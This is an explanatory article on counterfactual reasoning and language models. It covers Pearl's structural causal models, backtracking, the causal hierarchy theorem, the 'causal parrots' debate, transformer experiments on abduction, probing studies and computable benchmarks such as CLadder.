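# Counterfactual Reasoning in Language Models: Changing One Condition and Predicting How a Known Outcome Would Shift

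## What a counterfactual question asks

Counterfactual reasoning asks how a particular case would have turned out if something about it had been different. A doctor reviewing a death may wonder whether the patient would have lived on another drug, and a court may need to know whether an accident would have happened if the driver had kept to the speed limit. Philosophers and linguists have long studied sentences that express such thoughts, and in the 1990s computer scientists developed a method for calculating the answers. More recently, researchers have put counterfactual questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues.

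A counterfactual question starts from a *factual case*, the situation as it happened, with its known outcome. The *changed condition* is the one thing the question supposes was different. *Background factors* are hidden circumstances that helped produce the factual case, and they must stay the same in the imagined case. Anything the changed condition causes, directly or indirectly, is *downstream* of it and may also change.

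Suppose a woman with pneumonia took drug A and died, and her doctor wants to know whether drug B would have saved her. Her treatment and death are the factual case, and the switch to drug B is the changed condition. The strain of bacterium and the state of her heart are background factors, while the course of her fever and her survival depend on the drug. Some background factors may be missing from the doctor's notes, but her death is still evidence about them. If drug A saves most patients, one who died on it was probably sicker than most.

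### Structural causal models and the three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave these ideas their standard mathematical form, the structural causal model. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) traces it to the equation models that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s. A structural causal model consists of a set U of background factors, a set V of variables that the model explains, and a set F of functions, one for each variable in V. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) writes each function as V_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i are the direct causes of V_i and U_i are the background factors that affect it. The sign := means that the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. For example, air pressure determines a barometer's reading, so changing the pressure moves the needle, but pushing the needle by hand does not change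 the pressure.

The functions determine every other variable once the background factors U have values. All the uncertainty in the model is therefore uncertainty about U, described by a probability distribution P(U).

To suppose that X had been x, one replaces the equation that normally determines X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. This replacement is called an *intervention*. Without it, the supposition would contradict the model, because the original equations and the actual background factors together determine X's actual value. The symbol Y_x(u) stands for the value Y takes in the altered model when the background factors have the values u, which is the value Y would have had in situation u if X had been x.

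In practice nobody hands over u, and Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question begins by inferring it:

1. **Abduction.** Use what was observed in the factual case to infer the background factors, replacing P(U) with an updated distribution P(U | evidence).
2. **Intervention.** Replace the equation for X with X = x. (Pearl's own word for this step is "action".)
3. **Prediction.** Run the altered model with the inferred background factors and read off Y.

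### One altered condition, three answers

The following function comes from *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), by Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, who use short programs to test language models. The program draws a whole number r from 2 to 8, each with equal probability, and keeps it hidden. It then combines r with an input x:

- if x is above 15 and r is below 5, the result is x + r;
- if x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, the result is r × x;
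- if x is 15 or less, the result is r − x.

Someone runs the program with x = 10 and sees the result −6. What would the result have been with x = 20?

| Hidden r | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result with x = 10 | −8 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Result with x = 20 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |

The first step, abduction, is to infer r from the result. When x is 10, the result is r − 10, so a result of −6 means r is 4. The second step, intervention, sets x to 20 and leaves r at 4. The last step, prediction, is to work out the new result. Because 20 is above 15 and 4 is below 5, the program adds them, so the result would have been 24.

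Here the observation determines r exactly, but other observations might not. If the record showed only that the result was below −5, r could be 2, 3 or 4, and the best single answer would be 23, the average of 22, 23 and 24. If it showed only that the result was negative, it would rule out nothing, since every r gives a negative result with x = 10. Both conclusions assume that whoever chose x did not know r. Abduction therefore yields only as much about the particular case as the evidence contains, which is sometimes nothing.

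If we instead ignore the observed run and ask what to expect from a new one with x set to 20, the hidden number could be anything from 2 to 8. The answer is therefore the average of the whole bottom row, 589 divided by 7, or about 84.1.

A third person has only a file of past runs, without the run in question or the chance to make a new one. The operator in those past runs could see r and entered x = 20 only when r was 5 or more. If the four remaining values of r are equally common, the average result recorded alongside x = 20 is 130. That average describes the file correctly, but it is more than five times too high as an answer to what would have happened with x = 20 in the run where r was 4.

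Each of the three questions has its own notation:

- The **associational question** concerns P(Y | X=x), the distribution of the outcome Y among cases in which X was observed to be x. For x = 20 its average is 130.
- The **interventional question** concerns P(Y | do(X=x)), the distribution of Y when somebody sets X to x by hand, whatever would normally have determined X. Its average is about 84.1.
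- The **counterfactual question** concerns P(Y_x | X=x′, Y=y′), the distribution of the value Y would have had under x, given that in fact X was x′ and Y was y′. With x = 20, x′ = 10 and y′ = −6, the answer is 24.

Pearl arranges the three as rungs of a "ladder of causation", with counterfactual questions at the top. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) distinguishes the upper two rungs by the questions "What if I do ...?" and "What if I had done ...?".

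Questions on the top rung are the most demanding because even a perfect experiment can leave them open. Suppose that half of the patients given a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those given a placebo. The drug may do nothing, so that every patient who recovered would have done so anyway. Or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial's results would be the same either way. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered untreated in the first case and not in the second. As Pearl points out, no experiment can treat the same patient twice, with and without the drug. Some statisticians have gone further and called such claims unscientific.

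That does not hold for every question about the past. Researchers can sometimes use ordinary records to estimate how much a treatment changed the average outcome of the people who took it. For a single case, though, the answer generally depends on assumptions about the equations. The little program is easy to reason about because we can see its equations.

### Oswald and Kennedy

English speakers mark the difference between an associational and a counterfactual question with their verbs. The standard illustration goes back to the philosopher Ernest Adams, and it runs through the later work of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), the two sentences are:

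- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've.

Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Pearl explains the difference by how each sentence treats Kennedy's death. The first takes the death as a known fact, so if Oswald was not the killer, someone else must have been. Judging the second means imagining history without Oswald's shot, in which Kennedy may or may not die.

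*CoBe*, a test by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues of how well models rewrite short texts, expresses the contrast in formulas. Let A = 1 if Oswald shoots, B = 1 if Kennedy lives, and C = 1 if someone else shoots, and let T be the text that tells the story. The first sentence corresponds to P(T | A=0, B=0). Both conditions are observations, and the most likely story that fits them has another gunman. The counterfactual question is P(T_{A=0} | A=1, B=0, C=0). The facts of the actual case, in which Oswald acted alone, are to the right of the bar, and the supposition that he did not shoot appears only as a subscript. Since Oswald's shot did not cause anyone else to hold fire, C stays at 0 and Kennedy lives.

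Whether the second sentence is true depends on the facts of the case. It would be true if an accomplice had orders to fire should Oswald fail, because Oswald's failure would then cause the accomplice to shoot.

Stalnaker and Lewis analysed counterfactuals through possible worlds. Roughly, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the worlds most like ours among those where its supposition holds. The difficulty is in defining "most like". The philosopher Kit Fine considered the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started". A world where Nixon presses the button but a disconnected switch prevents the war is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so a naive measure of likeness makes the sentence false. This problem doesn't arise in a structural model, because pressing the button requires no change to the switch, so the switch stays connected. Lewis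 replied by refining the measure of likeness so that general resemblance counts for little.

### What changes and what stays

Answering a counterfactual question means changing one condition, working out what else would change as a result, and keeping the rest the same. Suppose a baker oversleeps on a Tuesday, the bread reaches the café late, the café sells no bread before nine, and it rains at noon. If the baker had woken on time, the bread would have arrived on time and the café would probably have sold some before nine. The rain would still have fallen, and the flour that arrived on Monday would still have been in the store. People often describe a counterfactual as changing one thing and keeping everything else the same, but taken literally, that gives the wrong answer here because it would keep the café's shelves empty.

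The rule holds because replacing one equation changes only the variable it produced and the variables that depend on that one. In the program, an answer that left the result at −6 would change too little, and one that drew a new r would change too much.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, describes a similar habit in terms of time. When people reason from a supposition about the present, they freely use whatever they know about the past but not everything they know about the future. Time is a decent guide to which facts to keep, but causation is a better one. The rain came after the baker woke, but it still belongs in the imagined Tuesday because the baker's waking didn't cause it.

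Mistakes about downstream effects can have practical consequences. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the case of a loan applicant who learns that an extra $5,000 of income would have secured the loan. Higher income usually means higher savings, and the bank's formula may use both. A prediction based on higher income but unchanged savings may therefore be wrong about what the bank would do.

Some counterfactual questions change one condition but deliberately hold fixed a variable that the condition would affect. In a hiring case, a court may ask whether the employer would have hired a woman had she been a man with the same qualifications, even if being a man would have led to different schooling. Pearl treats this as a question about a *direct effect*. Answering it requires a nested formula, in which the intermediate variables keep the values they would have had without the change.

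The other qualification, from Lewis, concerns the moment just before the change. Suppose a match is a foot from the striking surface at the instant when we imagine it being struck. If the past stayed exactly as it was until that instant, the match would have had to travel a foot in no time. Lewis therefore allows a short transition period in which the imagined history departs from the real one.

### Backtracking

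All of this assumes that the changed condition is imposed from outside and its causes stay the same. Another way to read the question, called *backtracking*, explains the changed condition by altering its causes.

Lewis takes an example from the philosopher P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would gladly help. Each conclusion sounds reasonable while one follows its argument. Lewis holds that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles the vagueness. In his view, the standard reading keeps the past fixed, and people adopt the other reading when an argument leads them to it but soon return to the standard one.

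The program gives the same split in numbers, provided that the operator in our run followed the practice in the file and entered 20 only when r was 5 or more. On the backtracking reading, x = 20 means that r must have been at least 5, so the answer is 100, 120, 140 or 160. Choosing among these requires a rule for how far the background factors may move. The smallest move takes r from 4 to 5 and gives 100. Von Kügelgen and colleagues include such a rule in the formal model as a distribution over imagined background factors given the actual ones. At one extreme, this distribution is the same regardless of what actually happened, and the background factors are drawn afresh. The average in the example is then 130, and the question is again the associational one.

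There are serious arguments for backtracking. If the world is deterministic, the laws of nature and the background conditions together fixed what happened, so for anything to have gone differently, either the laws or the conditions must have been different. The standard reading allows a local exception to the laws, which Lewis called a small miracle. Several philosophers, including Cian Dorr and Barry Loewer, prefer to keep the laws and change the background conditions. Some conditionals about the past also seem plainly true. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* (Bennett, 1984) gives the example that if Adlai Stevenson, who lost the 1952 American presidential election, had been President in 1953, he would have won that election. Diagnosis also reasons from effects back to causes, as when a mechanic asks how an engine would have had to differ to run smoothly. The philosopher Julian Reiss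 has argued that historians' counterfactuals are backtracking ones too.

Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that Lewis's own theory fails to keep the past fixed in many ordinary cases involving irreversible physical processes. This objection applies to the way Lewis derives the standard reading from similarity between worlds. It applies much less to Pearl's version, which holds the causes fixed by construction.

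One objection to backtracking is that, as in the program example, it gives no single answer until someone supplies a measure of closeness. Sometimes it gives no answer at all. If the only equation for Y is Y := X, a question that supposes X and Y differ has no backtracking answer, because no choice of background factors makes them differ. A deeper problem is that backtracking counterfactuals cannot show what causes what. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compare a model in which X causes Y, one in which Y causes X, and one in which a common factor causes both. With suitable equations, all three give identical backtracking answers, so these answers don't help decide whether the drug killed the patient. Backtracking is also a poor guide to deciding what to do. When Jim wonders whether to ask Jack for help, the quarrel has already happened, so it would be foolish to count on Jack being friendly.

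Psychologists have found that people use both readings. In 2013 work by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, which von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, participants were more likely to backtrack when a question explicitly mentioned the causes of the supposed event. Most did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects. "What would the outcome have been?" is a question about effects, so the standard reading fits it, and both Vashishtha and colleagues and Raghavan and colleagues use that reading in their tests. A looser wording may allow both readings, in which case a model that backtracks is not clearly wrong.

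### Three uses of the word "counterfactual"

Researchers who study language models use "counterfactual" to mean at least three different things, and results about one may not apply to the others.

The first is inference about a past case, as described so far, and the second is a familiar task with altered rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave models addition problems in base 9, programs in an invented version of Python that counts list positions from 1, and chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places. They wanted to find out whether a model had learned a general procedure or only its most common version. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. These tasks involve no past event, and they leave no hidden factor to infer because the prompt states the new rule in full. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore class them as interventional.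 This classification concerns what the tasks measure and does not make them less suited to the purpose for which Wu and colleagues designed them.

The third use refers to an edited text. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to turn negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. One editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The aim was to train classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to rely on the words that make a review positive and ignore accidental clues such as genre.

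Language models can now write the edits themselves. A prompt in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of changing "I love this movie" to "I dislike this movie". *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) defines a counterfactual example as a minimal edit that alters a model's prediction. This is a slightly different target, since an edit may change a classifier's prediction without changing how a person would read the review. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the same model labels a text, edits it to flip the label, and then labels the edited version.

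Editing of this kind starts with the desired outcome and searches for a change that produces it, which is the reverse of inference about a past case. A minimal edit to a film review changes few words, whereas a minimal change to a structural model alters only one equation but may affect the entire story. For example, a faithful account of November 1963 without Oswald's shot would need a great deal of rewriting.

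Grammar does not determine which use the speaker intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that speakers sometimes use the "had ... would have" form to argue that the supposition is true. For example, an archaeologist might say that intensive farming would have left certain traces, then report finding exactly those traces.

### Terms for language models and their training

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. In *pretraining*, a program adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The facts a model learns in training are its *stored knowledge*. It can also get facts from the *prompt*, the text it receives as input. Kennedy's death is in any large model's stored knowledge, whereas the run with x = 10 and the result −6 has to come from the prompt.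 A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

*Chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For the program, the model might work out from −6 = r − 10 that r is 4 and then add 20 and 4.

Developers often train a model further after pretraining. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers, which may include worked solutions by people or by a stronger model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model produces its own answers, and training reinforces the ones that a program confirms are correct. This method needs questions whose answers a program can check. A question about the r and x function qualifies, because running the function with r = 4 and x = 20 returns 24, but no program can check the answer to a question about Kennedy and Oswald.

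## Whether a network trained to predict text can learn counterfactual inference

During pretraining, a language model learns which words tend to follow which others and never intervenes in anything, so the task seems to belong on the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder. A theorem about the ladder may imply that such learning cannot reach the top rung, counterfactuals, however much data there is, but this depends on what the texts contain.

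### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that answering every question on one rung almost never settles the questions on a higher one. The equations for the trial described earlier, in which the recovery rate is 50% with or without the drug, come from one of the paper's examples. Two structural causal models fit the trial's results. In both, one coin flip decides whether a patient takes the drug, and another sets a background factor U to 0 or 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient recovers.

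- If the drug is **inert**, Y := U for everybody.
- If the drug is **double-edged**, Y := U for patients who take it and Y := 1 − U for patients who do not.

| Background factor | Inert drug, taken | Inert drug, not taken | Double-edged drug, taken | Double-edged drug, not taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | no recovery | no recovery | no recovery | recovery |
| U = 1 | recovery | recovery | recovery | no recovery |

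Researchers could not distinguish the two drugs from hospital records any better than from a trial, because under both models a quarter of the patients fall into each combination of treatment and outcome. But if a patient took the drug and recovered, U was 1, and that patient would certainly have recovered without treatment under the first model and could not have under the second.

For a given structural causal model, a rung *collapses* into a lower one if every model that agrees with that model on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher one. In the general theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues showed that the models with any collapse form a set of measure zero. Roughly, a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of containing a collapse. Their proof covers models without causal loops that have finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible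 values.

To separate the top two rungs, they take two hidden situations in which a patient would respond differently and swap the responses with a small probability. This leaves every experimental frequency the same but changes which responses occur together in the same patient. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reached a similar conclusion using different mathematics in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They found that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only for a "meager" set of models, a technical term for a negligibly small set.

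The rungs do collapse in some cases. If a coin flip sets X and Y copies X, an experiment answers every counterfactual question about them, because no background factor can make one case respond differently from another. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a proof that causal inference is impossible. Researchers often answer higher-rung questions by adding assumptions, such as a diagram of which variables influence which. The theorem rules out answering them, in general, from lower-rung data alone.

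The difference between the rungs can reverse a medical conclusion. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom happen to be naturally resistant to the disease. About 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who don't, so the drug looks helpful. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if no one did. At the counterfactual rung, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. Giving everyone the drug would be harmful, but the doctors had chosen well whom to give it to.

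### The "causal parrots" argument

If a language model has only bottom-rung data, the theorem would seem to rule out causal inference for a model of any size. But language models answer some causal questions correctly. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the data may already contain the causal conclusions, which would explain the correct answers without contradicting the theorem.

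Altitude, for example, affects temperature. A scientist could work this out from paired measurements of the two taken in many places, given some assumptions. A language model can get it from an encyclopedia article that states it. The article is bottom-rung data because the model only observes it, but the causal claim it contains belongs to a higher rung.

Zečević and colleagues make this precise with a *meta* structural causal model. A model is meta with respect to another if its observational distribution is enough to answer interventional questions about the other. For instance, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.791, presumably because wealth raises both. An ordinary model has chocolate and prizes among its variables. In the meta model, the variable is the causal diagram itself, with arrows from wealth to chocolate and to prizes.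 Anyone who observes that diagram can conclude that giving people more chocolate would not increase the number of prizes.

They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the training data contained the answer and giving it minimises the training error. The model would then be a parrot that repeats causal facts. This would also explain its mistakes, since the training data also contains false causal claims, and the model learns them the same way it learns true ones.

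The conjecture is hard to test. Proving it would require finding the source of the causal facts in the training data and showing that those facts are the best answers by the measure used in training. Zečević and colleagues consider both steps close to infeasible, so they tested only whether models give the right answers. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Luminous from Aleph Alpha, and OPT from Meta, all long since replaced by newer ones.

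One set of 20 questions concerned causal chains such as "A causes B, B causes C. Does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%. GPT-3 answered all 20 questions correctly when the prompt included worked examples. Zečević and colleagues do not count this as understanding, because a model may copy the reasoning in the examples. GPT-4 answered every question correctly without examples, but an earlier version of the paper was public when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the training data may have included the questions.

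A smaller test, which used chains of invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", fits the conjecture less well. GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly without worked examples, while GPT-3 got none right. Because the things are invented, GPT-4 can't have been repeating stored facts about them. It may have learned from text the general pattern that causes form chains. But if that counts as parroting, so does almost any skill that a person or machine learns from examples. Six yes/no questions are very little evidence either way, and none of them asks about a past case.

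Results were worse when the models had to recover whole causal diagrams from the names of the variables. GPT-4 did no better overall than GPT-3, and rewording the question could change the diagram that GPT-3's answers implied. A more favourable study, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, found that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed existing algorithms on a range of causal tasks. Zečević and colleagues reply that high accuracy on a popular benchmark of 108 cause-and-effect pairs does not amount to causal inference. The language models use only the names of the two variables, not the measurements, so they can get a pair right by recalling, for example, that altitude affects temperature.

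### What the theorem implies for a model trained on text

Zečević and colleagues recount that Pearl had dismissed large language models as "castles in the air". In a 2023 interview with Amstat News, however, he said that the restrictions of the ladder no longer hold for them, because their data is text, which may contain information from the second and third rungs.

In the drug example, the theorem applies to someone who sees only who took the drug and who recovered. Training text also includes reports of experiments, descriptions of how drugs work, and sentences such as "she would have lived if the ambulance had come sooner". A network that learns to predict this text is learning from people who had experimented or reasoned about causes, so the theorem does not show that the network's answers must be wrong.

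The theorem still limits what anyone can know. If no one has found out whether a drug does nothing or helps some patients and harms others, any written claim about it is a guess, and a language model can only guess, as doctors do.

Even then, trial results may narrow the answer. Bareinboim and colleagues mention a lower bound on the share of people who would recover only if treated. Under suitable assumptions, which a randomised trial satisfies, this share is at least the recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it. If 90% recover with a drug and 10% without it, at least 80% of all patients would recover only if treated. So of every 90 patients who took the drug and recovered, at least 80, or about 89%, would not have recovered without it. In the trial where both rates are 50%, the bound is zero and does not narrow the answer.

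The theorem is no obstacle when a question comes with its own equations, because a complete structural causal model determines the answers on every rung. Someone with the code of Vashishtha and colleagues' program can work out that the hidden number was 4 and that the result would have been 24. Getting this wrong would be a reasoning error, which the theorem doesn't predict.

A network may not learn to use causal information even when its training data contains it. *CausalNTP* (2026) found that standard next-word training on texts that mention causes before their effects was not enough to teach a network to predict from causes. Predictions also got worse when the order at test time differed from the order in training.

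Another reply to the parrots argument is that a network can learn from passive data how to discover causal facts absent from that data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network to imitate recordings of an expert program working on systems of five variables, A to E. In each recording, the expert set the variables one at a time, observed the effects, and then used what it had learned to push one chosen variable as high as possible. D did not influence E in any of these systems, even indirectly.

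The researchers then let the network act on new systems in which E depended mainly on D. It carried out the experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or following correlations. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text, could also apply a strategy of experimenting to new cases after a few examples with explanations in the prompt. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind* similarly argues that ChatGPT can learn decision-making by imitation, without having acted in the world during its training.

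These results count against the idea that a passively trained network can only repeat causal facts from its data. But they concern the second rung. The network had to experiment on each new system, and Lampinen and colleagues found that watching alone was not enough. No one can run an experiment to find out whether a dead patient would have lived on another drug, so the answer has to come from abduction.

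### Small networks that learn abduction

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether networks can learn abduction in a setting where every answer is a number. They used the equation y = βx + u, where β is a fixed slope and u is noise, a background factor that differs from case to case. A prompt consists of several pairs of x and y from the same equation, a marker that picks out one of the pairs, and a new value x_cf. The network must predict what y would have been in the chosen case if x had been x_cf. Since the noise in that case was y − βx, the right answer is

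y_cf = βx_cf + y − βx.

Suppose β is 2 and the chosen case has x = 1 and y = 5, so its noise was 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. If x had been 4, y would have been 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. If the noise averages 2 across cases, a network that ignored the chosen case and predicted y for a new case with x = 4 would give the interventional answer, 2 × 4 + 2 = 10.

The prompt gives neither β nor the noise, so the network has to estimate β from all the pairs, each with its own noise. The formula can also be written as y + β(x_cf − x), so an error in β shifts the prediction more when the imagined x is further from the real one. Estimating β as 1.9 would give 10.7 here.

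#### The invertibility condition

Miller and colleagues' Lemma 1 extends this calculation to other equations. Write the outcome as y = T(f(x), u), where f describes the effect of x and T combines it with the noise. The condition is that, for any fixed f(x), each outcome corresponds to exactly one value of u. One can then invert T to recover the noise and insert it into the imagined case:

y_cf = T(f(x_cf), T⁻¹(f(x), y)).

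The hidden noise does not appear on the right side, so the network only needs to learn a calculation on values it can observe or estimate. With multiplicative noise, y = βxu, β also cancels, and the counterfactual outcome is y × x_cf / x. If x was 2 and y was 10, then with x = 3 the outcome would have been 15.

The condition fails when different values of the noise lead to the same outcome. Suppose a patient has a fever whenever x + u is above 10, and the record shows only that the patient had a fever when x was 4. Then u was above 6. With x = 2, the patient would have had a fever only if u was above 8, and the record does not show whether it was. A counterfactual question may still have a probabilistic answer, but the observation does not determine a single value.

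The problem that the hierarchy theorem raises remains even when the equations are invertible. The equations for the inert and the double-edged drug are both invertible, since U can be computed exactly from a patient's treatment and outcome. But they give opposite answers, so one also has to know which equation is true. Miller and colleagues' networks got that knowledge from training. Every sequence in the main experiment came from an equation of the same form, and the training compared each prediction with the true counterfactual value. In the theorem's terms, the networks learned from third-rung data. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can learn to carry out the calculation, not whether it could discover the right equation from observations alone.

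#### Attention, depth and varied data

The main network was a small 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2. Miller and colleagues trained it from scratch on these number sequences. It learned the task, and its error was lower when the prompt included more examples.

*Attention* is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a sequence. Transformers with attention but without the usual processing layers in between also learned the task. A transformer with those layers but no attention did no better than always guessing the average of the correct answers. Its mean squared error stayed at about 169, the variance of those answers. Without attention, a transformer processes each position separately, so the values in the chosen example never reach the position where the network has to answer.

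Counterfactual inference does not require attention. Miller and colleagues also trained three kinds of recurrent network without attention (LSTM, GRU and Elman networks), which read a sequence step by step and carry a running memory. All three learned the task. The transformer needed fewer examples to reach a low error, but with long prompts it did not differ significantly from the LSTM and GRU networks. The task requires some way to bring information from the earlier case to the place where the network answers.

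Miller and colleagues also varied depth by spreading eight attention heads, which move information between tokens, over one, two, four or eight layers. Deeper networks made smaller errors. The single-layer network did no better with 50 examples than with one, which suggests that it could not estimate β from the prompt. Depth plausibly helps because the calculation has several stages, such as finding the chosen pair and estimating the slope, and later layers can build on the results of earlier ones.

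The training data also had to be varied. A hidden parameter determined the typical slope and noise in each sequence, and the researchers controlled how many different values it took across the training set. More variety led to lower errors, even when the test sequences came from a different distribution. Variety equivalent to about ten equally common values was enough for good performance.

Transformers trained on curved relationships and on multiplicative noise also did well, with errors 10 to 70 times smaller than the variance of the answers. The task became harder when the network had to solve more problems at once. The main experiments used five independent problems side by side. With 50, training had not finished after 200,000 steps, and with 250, the error remained at the level of guessing.

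#### The distance from natural language

In another experiment, the networks received a history of predator and prey numbers with random disturbances. They then had to predict the whole history again from different starting numbers, with the same disturbances. Errors fell as the histories got longer. This time the Elman network had the lowest average error and the transformer the highest, though the differences were within the margin of error. Miller and colleagues regard this as preliminary evidence that language models could write counterfactual stories, since a story also unfolds step by step.

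The experiments by Miller and colleagues show that the transformer design does not prevent abduction, but they fall well short of showing how far models trained on ordinary text have learned it. In the main task, a marker identifies the case each question is about, and the causal structure is always the same, with x affecting y and no hidden factor affecting both. A reader who wonders how a Tuesday would have gone if the baker had woken on time has no such help. The reader must work out from the words which events depend on the baker and which background factors matter, and much of the causal knowledge has to come from outside the text. The training also supplied the correct counterfactual answer for every question, which ordinary pretraining does not. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were small and their data artificial.

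### Answers that a model encodes but does not give

Researchers can study that question by examining a language model's internal computations while it answers. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict a piece of information from those numbers. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the hidden state contains that information in some form, though the model may not use it.

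In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) compared what probes found with what models answered. They selected 80 questions from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions with definite answers, in which the prompt contradicts common sense. The prompt might describe a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained the probes only on questions that agree with common sense, so the probes could not have learned the unusual answers directly.

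On each of eight models, the probe identified the answer that the prompt supports at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes/no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time, about as often as guessing. The models were open ones from 2023 and 2024, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's did not close as the models got larger. Probes that Ding and Zhang trained on randomly shuffled answers scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower than the real ones, so the probe's accuracy does not come merely from using a flexible classifier.

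Ding and Zhang use "causal tongue-tie" to describe a model that gives the wrong answer despite having an internal signal that matches the right one. They contrast this with the causal parrot, which gives the right answer without such a signal. A benchmark that records only answers can't detect either.

To test whether the model uses the information, they identified the direction in which the hidden state shifts when cause and effect trade places in a question. Removing this direction from one layer of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights cut the difference between its predictions for the two versions by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But adjusting the hidden state along the direction did not reliably change the model's yes/no answers. Copying in the entire hidden state from a similar common-sense question corrected 57% of the 42 answers the model had got wrong.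 That is a modest result, since answering yes or no at random would correct about half, although copying in unrelated hidden states did clearly worse.

The wording of the question made a much larger difference. The same Qwen model was right about 26% of the time when asked in the ordinary way whether one thing caused another, and about 99% of the time when it had to choose between two labelled options, one with the arrow from cause to effect and one with the arrow reversed. So the model could express the causal direction, but a benchmark of yes/no questions would not have shown this.

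Ding and Zhang acknowledge that in the main test the correct answer was partly mixed up with the format of the question, so a probe could have picked up the format instead. They built stricter question sets that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On these, a larger Qwen model's probe and its yes/no answers were both entirely correct. That supports the claim that the model represents causal direction, but it leaves no gap in accuracy between the probe and the answers to explain. The probes were also sensitive to phrasing, and a probe trained on one wording averaged only about 67% on others.

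The more important limit for counterfactual inference is that the probes tested only for the direction of a causal link. Answering many counterfactual questions requires knowing which of two things causes the other, but that knowledge is not enough. A model could represent the direction perfectly without inferring anything about the background factors of a particular case.

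## Tests whose right answer can be computed

Real cases do not come with answers to counterfactual questions. Researchers therefore test whether a language model can infer background factors by inventing small worlds in which they know every equation and hidden value. They run the equations once to get the factual case, replace one equation, and run them again with the same hidden values. They give the language model a description of the equations and perhaps some facts about the first run, and a program compares the model's answer with the result of the second run.

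Computing the right answer is easiest when the equations are computer code, as in *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026). The paper points out that understanding a system and reasoning about what would have happened in it are separate abilities. For example, someone who knows the laws of motion must still work out where a ball would have landed with a harder push. The paper also has the language model predict every variable in the system, because it could guess a single one correctly. Guessing matters most in tests with yes/no answers, where it scores about 50%.

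### CLadder

The best-known early test of this kind is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. A program picks a type of question, a causal diagram and a set of probabilities, works out the answer, and uses templates to write the problem as a story in English. The ten types of question cover all three rungs of Pearl's ladder, and every answer is yes or no. Some stories agree with common sense, some contradict it, and some use nonsense words.

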